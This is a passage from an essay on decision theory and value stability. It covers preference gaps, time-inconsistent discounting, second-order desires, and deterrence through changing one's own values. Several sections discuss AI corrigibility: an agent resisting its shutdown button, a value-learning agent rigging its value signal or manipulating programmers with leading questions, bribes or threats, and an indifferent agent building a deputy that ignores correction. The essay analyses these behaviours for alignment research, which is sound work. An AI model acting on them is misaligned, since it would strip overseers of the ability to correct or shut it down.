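The agent can still go wrong by tossing a coin between the first two plans. The toss is worth 0.35 by one function and 0.65 by the other, and the third plan is better by both. Thornley often describes agents with gaps as choosing at random between options they can't rank, so they need to judge the coin toss as a plan in its own right. Otherwise they can randomize between two acceptable plans and get a result that is worse by their own preferences, which is the kind of waste that Wentworth and Lorell's contract removes.

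### Would the agent keep its gaps?

The dispute matters to Thornley because of the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI agent that won't resist being switched off or try to get itself switched off. An agent with complete preferences would be neutral between shutdown and continued operation only if it valued them exactly equally, so any small change to either would end its neutrality. An agent with a preferential gap between them would stay neutral despite small changes. Thornley's proposal therefore depends on whether an agent with gaps would keep them.

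Thornley concedes that the usual argument for goal preservation gives an agent with gaps in its preferences no reason to keep them. Suppose the fruit agent could adopt a cut-off of 50%. Its new utility function would value the banana halfway between the values given by its two current functions, so a lottery that is worse than another by both current functions would also be worse by the new one. Unlike Gandhi after the pill, the agent's later self would therefore never choose a lottery that the agent now considers worse than another on offer, and the agent has no objection to the change. Its later self would object to changing back, because an agent with gaps might take a banana over a 60% ticket, which would be a loss of 0.1 by the new utility function. Like the satisficer that appoints a maximiser, the agent can make a change that it wouldn't later reverse.

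Thornley considers two remedies. One is to train the agent to value its present pattern of preferences for its own sake. The other relies on an argument by Tim L. Williamson that agents will often prefer to keep their gaps, because filling them would lead to other choices that the agent now considers bad. Thornley found the short version of this argument unconvincing. It applies to careless changes, such as acquiring the inconsistent habits about the 30% and 50% tickets, but a single cut-off avoids the problem.

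The gaps might also disappear as the agent makes choices. Each time it turns something down, the memory rule narrows what it may choose later, and after enough choices it might behave like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent has taken all its possible future choices into account from the start. For example, a mule that can't rank hay against water may arbitrarily pick a plan that leads to the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water.

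Trammelling can occur when new options appear that the agent hadn't thought of, but Petersen proves a limit on it. Suppose an agent can rank teas against each other and coffees against each other, but never a tea against a coffee. However many choices it makes, it can still choose either the best tea or the best coffee. The proof leaves out chance events and assumes that options fall into separate classes, as teas and coffees do here. The fruit agent's options don't, because it can rank a banana against a 90% ticket, and a 90% ticket against a 50% ticket, but not a banana against a 50% ticket.

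Commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that Petersen has only moved the trammelling to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. If the plan involves its shutdown button staying unpressed, the agent might stop people from pressing it. Petersen replies that an agent that picks the banana today may pick the ticket when it faces the same choice afresh, which an agent that preferred bananas wouldn't do. But Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans at the start isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and leaves that to the other conditions in Thornley's proposal.

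### Gaps that choices don't reveal

The same question arises for Hammond's theorem, which derives complete preferences from behaviour. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) summarises the theorem in plain language. Anthony DiGiovanni commented that the theorem shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as complete, not that the agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) had made the similar point that arguments from avoidable losses don't establish what procedure an agent should use to make decisions.

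Grilo's reply quotes an explanation from the AI model Claude. Hammond's norm must accept at least one option and may accept several. If it accepts both the banana and the 50% ticket, they count as equally good under the theorem. But an agent that couldn't compare them and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way.

That is true of a single pair, but a third option can distinguish the two cases. If the agent is also willing to choose either the banana or a 60% ticket, but never chooses a 50% ticket over a 60% one, it can't find all three equally good. It has a gap, and its behaviour violates Hammond's conditions. The agent that adopts a cut-off of 50% meets them if it is willing to choose either option at exactly 50%. It may have adopted this cut-off only because it had to choose somehow, and still see no reason to think that a 60% ticket is better than a banana. Its choices would be the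 same as those of an agent that did think so.

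## Agents that foresee, want or are unsure about a change in their values

An agent that fills the gaps in its preferences has no reason to object to the result. Other agents can foresee a disagreement. They may know that tomorrow they will reverse their ranking of the same options, wish that different desires moved them, or still be learning which values they are supposed to have. Such an agent can judge the change only by a standard that the change does not affect.

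### Half value for everything after today

Suppose an agent halves the value of everything that isn't available today. It can have 10 tomorrow or 15 in two days. Today these are worth 5 and 7.5, so it plans to wait for the 15. Tomorrow the 10 will be worth 10 and the 15 still 7.5, so the agent will take the 10. It learns nothing in the meantime and uses the same rule on both days.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traces such reversals to discounting that depends on how far away a date is. The weight given to the date then changes every day as it approaches, whereas a weight attached to the date itself stays the same, as when someone looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday. Strotz proves that an agent that discounts by distance in time will always keep to its plans only if its discount rate is constant.

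To see why, let λ(n) be the weight of something n days away, with λ(0) = 1. Today the agent weighs the day after tomorrow against tomorrow in the ratio λ(2)/λ(1). Tomorrow it will weigh the same two days in the ratio λ(1)/λ(0). The plan survives only if these ratios are equal. For the agent in the example, they are 1 and 0.5. The ratios must also match for every later pair of days, so each extra day of delay has to multiply the weight by the same factor.

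Impatience alone doesn't cause the problem. An agent that halved the value for each day of delay would rate the 10 at 5 and the 15 at 3.75 today, and at 10 and 7.5 tomorrow, so it would choose the 10 on both days. The realistic agent that never installs a worse policy also discounts at a constant rate. Without that assumption, it could disagree with its later self in the same way.

Strotz describes two responses open to an agent that foresees the reversal. It can *precommit*, by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it, or it can *plan consistently*, like McClennen's sophisticated chooser. Suppose the agent in the example can also take 6 today:

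- If it doesn't foresee the reversal, it turns down the 6 in order to wait for the 15, and then takes the 10 tomorrow. By today's standard it ends up with 5.
- If it foresees the reversal but can't bind itself, it takes the 6.
- If it can bind itself, it gets the 15, which is worth 7.5 today. It would pay up to 1.5 for the means to do so.

Strotz chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, earlier writers had noticed that people pay to restrain themselves. The economist Alfred Marshall, for instance, observed that poor people bought coal or alcohol in small amounts when a larger stock would have been cheaper. Strotz was the first to explain this by the way people discount delayed rewards. Strotz thinks that people are unsure what they will want and what opportunities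 they will have, so they also pay to keep their options open and don't bind themselves more often.

### Which part should the agent keep?

Binding a later self is different from altering it. Strotz's article opens with lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering for them, tells his crew to tie him up and to add more ropes if he begs for release. The ropes restrain him but don't change what he will want. If the agent in the example could instead rewrite its later self, it would want that self to rank the coming days as it ranks them today. Today it gives every day from tomorrow onwards the same weight, one half, so it would turn itself into an agent with no impatience, starting tomorrow. The new agent would discount at a constant rate of zero, so it would wait for the 15 and have no wish to rewrite itself again.

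The agent can't keep both its rule and its current ranking of the 10 and the 15. If it leaves itself alone, the ranking will reverse, so it has to rewrite itself and give up the rule to keep the ranking. An agent that judges its options by their results will do this to preserve its goals, which is the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill.

A person's present self may not deserve that much authority over their later selves. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the estate until he dies, and then the next takes over. Each brother cares about all of them but has favourites, and an irrevocable trust would let the first impose his preferences on the rest. Strotz doubts that we can say whose preferences should count. He tentatively suggests letting people bind themselves as long as the restriction starts a couple of years later, because a person can probably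 judge well between two dates when both are far off.

Reversals can also occur in agents that don't neglect the future. *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) argues that a consistently forward-looking agent must care about its overall well-being in every future period, not just its enjoyment of each one, and concludes that such an agent is necessarily time-inconsistent.

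A short calculation helps explain this. Suppose an agent gives its well-being tomorrow a weight of 0.5, its well-being in two days a weight of 0.25, and so on, which looks like discounting at a constant rate. Its well-being on any day consists of that day's enjoyment plus what it gains from its prospects. One unit of enjoyment in two days adds 0.25 directly to today's well-being. It also adds 0.5 to tomorrow's well-being, which adds another 0.25 to today's, for a total of 0.5. One unit of enjoyment tomorrow also adds 0.5. The total is the same for every later day, so this agent halves the value of all enjoyment after today, as the agent in the example does.

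People can also learn to stop reversing their plans, and Strotz distinguishes two ways this happens. Some people's upbringing changes their tastes, so they really do discount at a constant rate and have no use for a binding promise. Others only learn to behave as if they discounted at a constant rate. They still bind themselves when they get the chance, and they sometimes lapse into a spending spree. Someone who never saw them do either might think the two groups had the same values.

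Shefrin (2025) notes that economists typically use "changing utility functions" to mean that people appear to change their minds over time. The term covers people who keep putting things off and people who abandon their plans for taking risks once events unfold. It also fits the agent that prizes certainty and the agent that halves the value of future outcomes, although neither ever changes its rule.

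### The boy with the marbles

The Sirens' song affects what Ulysses believes as well as what he wants. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) describes Ulysses as believing that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but also that once he hears the song he will think it the way to peace and happiness. Van Fraassen asks whether a rational person can foresee such a change without already being in some kind of trouble.

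He begins with a boy, Pierino, who is indifferent today between one block and three marbles. Pierino knows that in a year he will be indifferent between one marble and three blocks. A trader gives him one block for three marbles now, and a year later sells him back the marbles for nine blocks. Pierino has no objection to either trade, but together they leave him with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. We can't explain this by saying Pierino enjoyed having an extra block for a year, because then he would have preferred the first trade instead of being indifferent to it. We also can't say he will refuse the second trade, because he knows he will be indifferent to that one too.

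To avoid such losses, Pierino has to keep his present valuation within the range of valuations he thinks he may have later. He can value a block at three marbles today if he thinks he may value it at anything from one to five next year, but not if he is sure he will value it at a third of a marble.

Van Fraassen's *General Reflection Principle* applies the same requirement to beliefs, and he no longer justifies it by the threat of losing money. Suppose a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every evening, although his own procedures guarantee that he will lower it below 20% by morning. Something is clearly wrong with his procedures, even if nobody bets against him.

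The agent that values any future payoff at half its present worth fails the test for values. Today it is indifferent between receiving 10 tomorrow and 10 in two days. Tomorrow it will be indifferent between receiving 5 immediately and 10 a day later. A trader can therefore swap the agent's 10 tomorrow for 10 in two days, then tomorrow give it 5 in exchange for that later 10. The agent ends up with half of what it started with.

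Van Fraassen defends the principle in Ulysses's case by considering how much control Ulysses will have over his opinions. If Ulysses can manage them, he should commit himself to changing them only in ways that he now considers rational. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a poor diet causes people to believe in materialism, and that her own diet is about to become poor in the same way. She should resolve not to trust any new sympathy for materialism that she can't support with reasons. If the song instead deprives Ulysses of control, his shouts from the mast don't express his opinion, any more than if he were talking in his sleep. In either case, he doesn't foresee a genuine opinion that contradicts his present one.

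This defence works better for beliefs than for values. The scientist can tell good reasons for believing in materialism from the effects of her diet, because her beliefs can be checked against evidence. The agent that halves the value of future rewards has no such standard for its values. It won't be drunk or enchanted tomorrow, and the same rule it follows today will make it want the 10. If it could disown tomorrow's ranking merely because it differed from today's, the principle would no longer rule anything out.

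### Foreseen regret and foreseen approval

In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed a similar principle for desires, called Desire Reflection. How much an agent desires something now should equal the average of how much it may desire it later, weighted by probability:

```
D₁(A) = E₁(D₂(A))
```

The principle allows tastes to change. An agent can like apples best today and know that it will like bananas best tomorrow, as long as it already wants tomorrow's fruit to be a banana. The agent that halves the value of the future violates the principle however we scale its desires, because it ranks the 10 and the 15 in opposite orders on the two days.

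Arntzenius used the principle against evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good an outcome one should expect on learning that one has done it. *Desire Reflection*, a response from the same year, retells the argument. Mary faces a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in an open box and possibly $10 in a closed one, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, taking only the closed box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. Later, when she no longer remembers what she took, she sees what was in the closed box. Whatever she sees, she will hope she took both, since that would have brought her $1 more. She knew this before she chose, so her desires violate the principle.

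The response shows that the same thing can happen without a predictor. Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket that gives her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she has a 0.01% chance of winning the money even if she doesn't buy one. Buying is worth $499 on average and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she should buy. Later she forgets whether she bought a ticket and learns only whether she won. If she won, she hopes she didn't pay for a ticket, and if she didn't win, she hopes she at least saved her dollar. So when she buys the ticket, she can already be sure that she will later hope she didn't.

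Mary makes no mistake, and she wants money throughout. Once she knows whether she has won, the ticket can no longer affect the outcome, so only its price matters to her. Schwarz informally states Arntzenius's principle as the claim that something is desirable if it would be desirable given every answer to some question. If the question is whether Mary wins, not buying looks better given either answer, even though it is much worse than buying.

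*Desire Reflection* puts a conditional principle in its place. On the assumption that you will later desire something to degree x, you should desire it to degree x already:

```
D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x
```

Mary satisfies this. She will rate not having bought a ticket at $1,000 only if she wins, and winning without a ticket is worth $1,000 to her from the start. But the principle holds only if her desires change in response to evidence, not to, say, a knock on the head. The value she places on each complete outcome must stay fixed while she learns which outcome she is in, so the principle doesn't help an agent that expects those values to change.

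Foreseen approval can also mislead an agent. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding to work on a paper rather than go to a movie because she would be glad the next day that she had. This reasoning seems sensible if she will still care about the same things the next day. But if Gandhi took the pill, he might well be glad he had, and this gives him no reason to take it now.

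### Addicts who want other desires

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons are distinctive because they care which of their desires move them. Frankfurt's *unwilling addict*, as MIT OpenCourseWare explains, has a desire to take a drug and a desire not to take it, and she wants to act on the second. A *wanton* addict has the same two desires but doesn't care which one prevails. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of course notes, describes a third addict, the *willing addict*, who wants the desire for the drug to move him. If he were about to lose that desire, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back. He would choose successors with the same addiction, while the unwilling addict would choose successors without it.

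Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) models such conflicts as rankings of rankings. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining, and also prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining. This seems to clash with the argument for goal preservation. If the smoker judged a change only by whether it led her to smoke, she would reject anything that made her abstain, so she must care about something besides smoking.

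She may want to lose the craving because of its other results, such as illness or irritability at work. We can test whether results are all she cares about by asking what she would give up to lose the craving if it never affected what she did or what happened to her. If she would give up nothing, her wish to want something else is only a judgement about results. The paperclip maximiser that accepts 200 million paperclips for becoming a staple maximiser has a preference of this kind. It prefers to prefer staples only because it is offered the paperclips.

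*Persons and Preferences* defends revision in such cases, arguing that one should revise a preference if doing so would bring about what the preference was for. One objection is that an agent's present preferences make it averse to what it would do after the revision, and so prevent it from revising them. The paper answers that this aversion is rational only if it is rational to keep those preferences, which is the question at issue. A simpler answer is enough for the paperclip maximiser. It dislikes making staples only because of the paperclips it would otherwise have made, and it has already subtracted those from the 200 million.

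If the smoker would pay to lose the craving even when it made no other difference, she cares about the desire itself. This gives her a reason to change it, which she has to weigh against her other reasons. Suppose an addict rates an evening with the drug at 6 and an evening without it at 4, and subtracts 5 for any evening on which she has the craving. Tonight she will have the craving whatever she does, so taking the drug is worth 1 and abstaining is worth −1. If a clinic removed the craving, she would abstain and her evenings would be worth 4. She should therefore take the drug tonight and book the treatment for tomorrow.

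This fits the conclusion of *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011), which argues that preferences about preferences are relevant to an action only insofar as the action changes or maintains an ordinary preference, and rejects the view that they override ordinary ones. If the addict subtracted only 1 for the craving, an evening with both the craving and the drug would be worth 5, and she would turn the clinic down while still wishing she didn't have the craving. But refusing the drug tonight could be sensible if it weakened the craving. With the original numbers, refusing would lose her 2 tonight. If it had an even chance of ending the craving for good, it would gain her an average of 1.5 on each later evening, so two more evenings would make up for the loss.

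*Preference over preferences* (2025), a paper in economic theory, uses the term differently. There, to prefer a preference is to prefer *behaving* as if one had it, so what matters is willingly giving up one thing for another. An addict with this kind of preference would subtract the 5 for choosing the drug and nothing for craving it. Taking the drug tonight would then be worth 1 and abstaining 4, so she should refuse it even if the craving never goes away. She and the addict who books the treatment could both say that they wish they preferred to abstain, but only the addict who books the treatment needs her desires to change.

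The addict who goes to the clinic ranks whole situations, including what she wants in them as well as what she does. She keeps this ranking throughout the treatment, and it matters to her that she does. If the clinic removed both her craving and her dislike of having it, she would abstain for now, but she would have less reason to refuse if someone later offered to bring the craving back. By her present ranking, she should choose a treatment that leaves the dislike in place.

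### An agent that has to find out what it values

Some researchers, including Daniel Dewey in 2011, have suggested building artificial agents that learn their values, because it is hard to write down everything people care about. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that such an agent already has some values while it is learning others, and may steer its learning toward the values it prefers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, ask leading questions, or use bribes and threats.

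Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its correct utility function is u1 or u2. It can do X, which is worth 10 if u1 is correct and nothing otherwise, or Y, which is worth 4 if u2 is correct and nothing otherwise. Before it acts, it may receive a signal that names one of the two functions, and it will then pursue that one. An honest signal names the correct function. The agent can also rig the signal so that it always names u1. How much each possibility is worth depends on how the agent evaluates what it will do later:

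| How the agent scores its later choice | No signal | Honest signal | Rigged signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| By today's even mixture of u1 and u2 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| By whichever function the signal names | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| By whichever function is correct, with the signal as evidence | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Without a signal, the agent does X, which has an even chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. With an honest signal, it does X half the time and Y half the time. If the agent scores these choices by its current mixture of utility functions, X is worth 5 and Y is worth 2. The average is 3.5, which is less than the 5 it expects from always doing X, so it avoids the signal. If it scores each choice by the function that the signal indicates, it gets 10 for X or 4 for Y, for an average of 7. But it can then get 10 every time by rigging the signal to always indicate the function that favors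 X.

An agent that treats the signal as evidence also expects 7 from an honest signal, because it will then always do the right thing. A rigged signal gives it no evidence, and if it followed one it would do X, which still has only an even chance of being worth anything. It would give up as much as 2 for an honest signal and nothing for a rigged one.

### Conditions that remove the motive to manipulate

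Armstrong illustrates the problem with a deliberately silly example. An agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if baking cakes is the right goal, and each death is worth 1 if causing deaths is. The agent's current values give each goal half weight, so one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it doesn't ask for guidance, it causes three deaths and gets 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half, so an agent that scores its later choices by today's values expects only 1 from asking.

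To avoid this mistake, the agent has to consider each possible world separately, and weight each utility function by the probability that it is correct in that world. It picks the action a that maximises

```
Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u P(u is correct | w) × u(w)
```

where w ranges over worlds, u over utility functions, and e is the evidence so far. With this formula, the agent judges what it does after being told "cake" by how much cake is worth in a world where it has been told that.

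The formula isn't enough by itself. Suppose the agent knows that if it asks, the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay evenly divided between cake and death and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. It therefore avoids asking, even though it already knows the answer. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have been eager to ask and would have given something up to do so.

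Armstrong's remedy is a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects, on average, to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now. In the example with X and Y, an honest signal meets this condition because it moves the probability of u1 to 1 or 0 with equal chances, so the average stays at 0.5. An agent that believes even a rigged signal would expect the probability to rise from 0.5 to 1, which violates the condition. Armstrong compares the condition to van Fraassen's principle for beliefs. An agent that knows it will be told "cake" should already value only cake, in which case it gains nothing by not asking.

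A further loophole involves statements that mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can produce three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which. It will find out before it acts. Left to itself, it will produce three of the easy one, worth 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the *hard* one is right, it will produce only one, worth 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet the statement treats cakes and deaths alike, so the average probability of each stays at 0.5 and the agent satisfies the condition. Armstrong therefore extends the condition to probabilities that depend on a fact. For any fact h, utility function u and action a,

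```
E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)
```

If the agent would learn by asking that deaths can't be right when they are easy, it must already believe this even if it doesn't ask. It will then do the hard thing whether or not it asks, so it has no motive to stay ignorant.

Armstrong allows that this condition may be too strong and may have to apply only to some facts. The rigged signal illustrates why. Let h be the fact that the signal names u1. Given h, an agent that treats the signal as evidence assigns u1 a probability of 1 if the signal is honest and 0.5 if the agent has rigged it. The agent's action changes how strongly h supports u1, so the agent violates the condition, although it is the only one in the table that responds sensibly. The condition is more plausible for facts that the agent can't influence, such as which of two things is easy to make.

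An agent that meets Armstrong's requirements doesn't try to avoid learning about its values, and wants to learn about them only to make better decisions. The weights it gives to u1 and u2 can change completely, but its view of how the correct values depend on the state of the world has to stay fixed. If designers get this view wrong, for example by defining the correct values as whatever the programmers say, the agent has a reason to control what the programmers say. Armstrong also considers giving the agent an additional desire to learn its values, which could be useful early on. But such an agent might avoid people who could make it less certain of what it had learned. The paper states the requirements but doesn't show how to build an agent that meets them.

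### Paying an agent for the values it loses

Armstrong describes how to build a simpler agent that doesn't care whether its values change. The idea comes from an earlier proposal for making an agent accept shutdown. In that proposal, Armstrong changes the agent's utilities, because giving it the false belief that nobody will ever press its off switch could have unpredictable effects. The shutdown signal passes through a chance device that almost always lets it through. Each world in which the signal gets through has the same utility as the otherwise identical world in which the device blocked it. The agent then behaves as if shutdown were impossible, though its beliefs remain accurate. It has no motive to disable the switch or to protect it, so it might take the switch apart for raw materials.

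To make an agent indifferent to a change of values, Armstrong adds a payment at the moment of the change. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, its new utility function becomes

```
v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch is blocked)
```

Suppose the agent starts with utility function u1 and expects 10 from doing X. Its programmers then switch it to u2, under which it expects 4 from doing Y. Its new function is u2 − 4 + 10. The constants don't affect its choices, so it does Y and gets 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, the same as it would have expected without the switch. It therefore has no reason to prevent the switch or to bring it about. According to Armstrong's Theorem 4.1, such an agent acts purely on the old function before the change and purely on the new one afterwards. The design requires a bound on how much utility the agent can ever produce.

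In the example with the signal, an indifferent agent that starts with the even mixture of u1 and u2 expects 5 whether it gets no signal, an honest one or a rigged one, so it has no motive to rig the signal. But it would rig the signal if doing so brought an extra 0.01 by its present values, while an agent that treats the signal as evidence would lose nearly 2 by doing the same.

The indifferent agent also does not prepare for its future values. If it could raise the value of Y from 4 to 40 before the switch, it would gain nothing, because the compensation would subtract 40 instead of 4. It would even destroy everything it was about to value if doing so brought a tiny gain by its present values. Armstrong acknowledges this may be undesirable but says indifference requires it.

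The agent can also waste opportunities that its present values favor. Suppose it can gain 3 units of u1 now or 5 later, but not both, and knows that its values will change in between. The payment depends on what it would have achieved if the device had blocked the switch. In that case it would have waited and gained 5, so it waits. After the switch it no longer cares about u1, and it gains neither the 3 nor the 5.

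This agent keeps its rule for accepting changes, and Armstrong wants it to resist any change that doesn't follow the rule. But he reports two problems that he, Nate Soares and others raised in a paper on corrigibility. The agent might not be motivated to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and it might create other agents that lack this machinery. For example, an indifferent agent that maximises u1 could build a deputy that also maximises u1 but ignores the programmers' signal. When the programmers later switch the agent to u2, the deputy will keep doing X.

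## An agent whose values other people can read

An agent that is content with its values and able to keep them may still do better by giving them up if other people can see what they are. Suppose that an attack would lower an agent's utility by 100, and that retaliating would lower it by a further 50 and achieve nothing, so the agent wouldn't retaliate. Potential attackers can see this, and they attack with probability 0.5. If they saw that the agent would retaliate, the probability would be only 0.05.

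| | Chance of attack | Cost of an attack | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Becomes a retaliator | 0.05 | 150 | 7.5 |

The agent should become a retaliator by its present values, even though retaliation is a pure waste by those values. It would still do better by changing if it lost far more from retaliating. The two options are equal only when that loss reaches 900, since 0.05 × (100 + 900) = 50.

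Gandhi refused the pill because he expected it to lead to less of what he valued. This agent expects changing its values to lead to more of what it values now, as did the paperclip maximiser that could gain 200 million paperclips by switching to staples. But this agent benefits because other people respond to the values they see in it, not because someone offers it a reward for switching.

If attackers sometimes mistook a retaliator for an easy target, the change in values would benefit the agent only if they recognised a retaliator more than about 37% of the time. A perfect bluff would be better still, with an expected loss of 5, because a bluffer never has to hit back. The agent should prefer a real change only if a bluff would fool attackers less than about 94% of the time.

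### Why the stability theorems don't apply

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents and the theorem about a leader's choice of successor both assume that the situations a successor will face don't depend on which successor the agent chooses. Deterrence violates this assumption. If an attack comes, the agent's present self loses 100 and a retaliator loses 150. If no attack comes, neither loses anything. The present self would therefore do at least as well on average if both were equally likely to be attacked. But a retaliator is attacked only a tenth as often, so it loses less on average.

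Both theorems remain true because they don't cover such cases. An agent can meet the leader's definition of stability and still turn itself into a retaliator. The attackers care about what the agent would do, not how it thinks, so they are unlike an environment that penalises programs for being written in C++.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers a moral version of the problem. A nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. Yet retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation knows that it would be wrong. Kavka draws three conclusions:

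- It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
- A rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, although a vengeful one can.
- It can therefore be right for a good agent to try to corrupt itself.

We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention also has what Kavka calls "autonomous effects", which don't depend on anyone carrying it out, and if the deterrence works, the threatened act never happens.

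To form the intention to retaliate, a good agent has to start a process that will change its values, such as a programme of re-education. Making a pledge isn't enough, because the agent would still see conclusive reasons against retaliating. Kavka compares such an agent to a lazy student who enrols at a fine college in the hope of picking up the other students' habits.

Strategists had already suggested handing the decision to retaliate to vengeful people or automatic machines, and Kavka adds the agent's own future self. An agent that is already partly corrupt may also have reason not to reform, since reform would remove the deterrent.

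Kavka expects such situations to be rare, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) accepts that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to carry it out, but denies that the paradox has anything to do with nuclear deterrence as the United States actually practised it.

### The armed robber

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives an example based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it and tells the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats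 can no longer influence him, so the robber's best option is to flee.

Promises can create the same need. In another of Parfit's cases, a driver whose car has broken down in the desert promises a stranger a large reward for taking him home. He can pay only once he is home, when paying will no longer benefit him. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly, so the stranger doesn't believe him and leaves him in the desert. The driver would have been better off if he had been trustworthy.

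Someone who accepts the self-interest theory, on which the rational aim is for one's own life to go as well as possible, should therefore sometimes acquire motives that will lead her to act against her own interests. If everyone would do better by believing a different theory, those who follow the self-interest theory should make themselves stop believing it. Parfit calls such a theory *self-effacing*.

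Parfit argues that this is no objection to the theory, because a theory can be correct even if believing it has bad effects. It doesn't support the replacement theory either. If the self-interest theory is true, an incompatible replacement is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, its recommendations give no reason to accept the replacement. Likewise, the agent that makes itself a retaliator hasn't discovered that retaliation is good or that its old values were mistaken.

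Parfit suspects that if everyone always tried to bring about the best outcome, the outcome would be worse. People get much of their happiness from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people. They also find it easy to believe that the death of someone they hate would be for the best. A consequentialist may therefore have reason to cultivate a strong reluctance to kill, even in some cases where she believes killing would do good.

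Other people can change in response. Parfit suggests that if some people always carry out their threats, others should become people who always ignore threats. If the attackers in the first example ignored threats, they would strike a retaliator half the time too, and becoming a retaliator would raise the agent's expected loss from 50 to 75.

### A device in the head or a new desire

In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) distinguishes two ways an agent can become a retaliator. It can install a kind of doomsday machine in its own head, which will make it retaliate after an attack regardless of what it wants at the time. Or it can change its preferences so that it will want to retaliate.

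The device does not change the agent's values, just as the ropes did not change what Ulysses wanted. After an attack, the agent would save 50 by switching the device off. Attackers who knew it could do this would have nothing to fear, so the agent must be unable to switch the device off.

An agent whose values others can read can make its threat to retaliate credible just by changing its preferences. Suppose an attack causes it a loss of 100, and retaliating adds another 50. If the agent comes to value retaliation after an attack at 60, its net loss is 90 if it retaliates and 100 if it doesn't, so it retaliates. The value has to lie between 50 and 150. If it were lower, the agent wouldn't retaliate, and attackers would see that. If it were higher, the agent would welcome an attack as a chance to retaliate.

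The new self also doesn't want to return to its old values. Before any attack, it expects to lose 4.5 as it is and 50 if it changes back. After an attack, changing back would stop it from retaliating, which it would count as a loss of 10. The usual argument for goal preservation therefore holds for the retaliator's values, although it failed for the agent's old ones. In MacIntosh's example, such an agent would become a pacifist again only if that brought about the retaliation, for instance because someone concerned for its character promised to retaliate on its behalf if it reformed.

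Lewis objects that fulfilling an implanted desire may not serve the agent's desires as a whole. That would be true if the agent valued retaliation at only 30. MacIntosh replies that the agent has to revise its whole ranking, so that after an attack it prefers retaliation to everything else.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, generalises this into the test that a set of preferences is rational to have only if no other set would serve those same preferences better. By this test, peaceful preferences could become irrational just because an enemy had got better at reading them, though it seems more natural to say that they had become disadvantageous to hold.

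The device and the new desire are equally good by the agent's original values in this example, but they might not be in others. A device that only responds to attacks can't affect anything else the agent does, whereas a new desire might lead the agent to oppose a peace treaty that would take away its means of retaliating. But the desire will still work if the lock on the device fails.

### Is it rational to retaliate?

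In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if adopting a deterrent intention is rational, then carrying it out when deterrence fails is rational too. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, and that we can approve of the first and condemn the second.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gives up part of the earlier view. He imagines a farmer who needs a neighbour's help with the harvest and will move to Florida soon afterwards. The neighbour will help only if the farmer sincerely intends to return the favour a week later. Gauthier thinks returning it is rational, even though doing so will by then only burden the farmer, because the farmer still ends up better off than if he had offered nothing.

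A single failed threat doesn't pass this test. If the agent in our example carries out its threat, it loses 150. Without the threat, the attacker would presumably have struck anyway, and the agent would have lost only 100. According to Gauthier, a rational agent therefore can't sincerely make such a threat.

A general policy of making threats can pass, however. Suppose the agent will meet 20 potential attackers. With the policy, it expects one attack and a loss of 150, including the loss from retaliating. Without the policy, it expects ten attacks and a loss of 1,000. If one attack comes, the agent can retaliate and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy.

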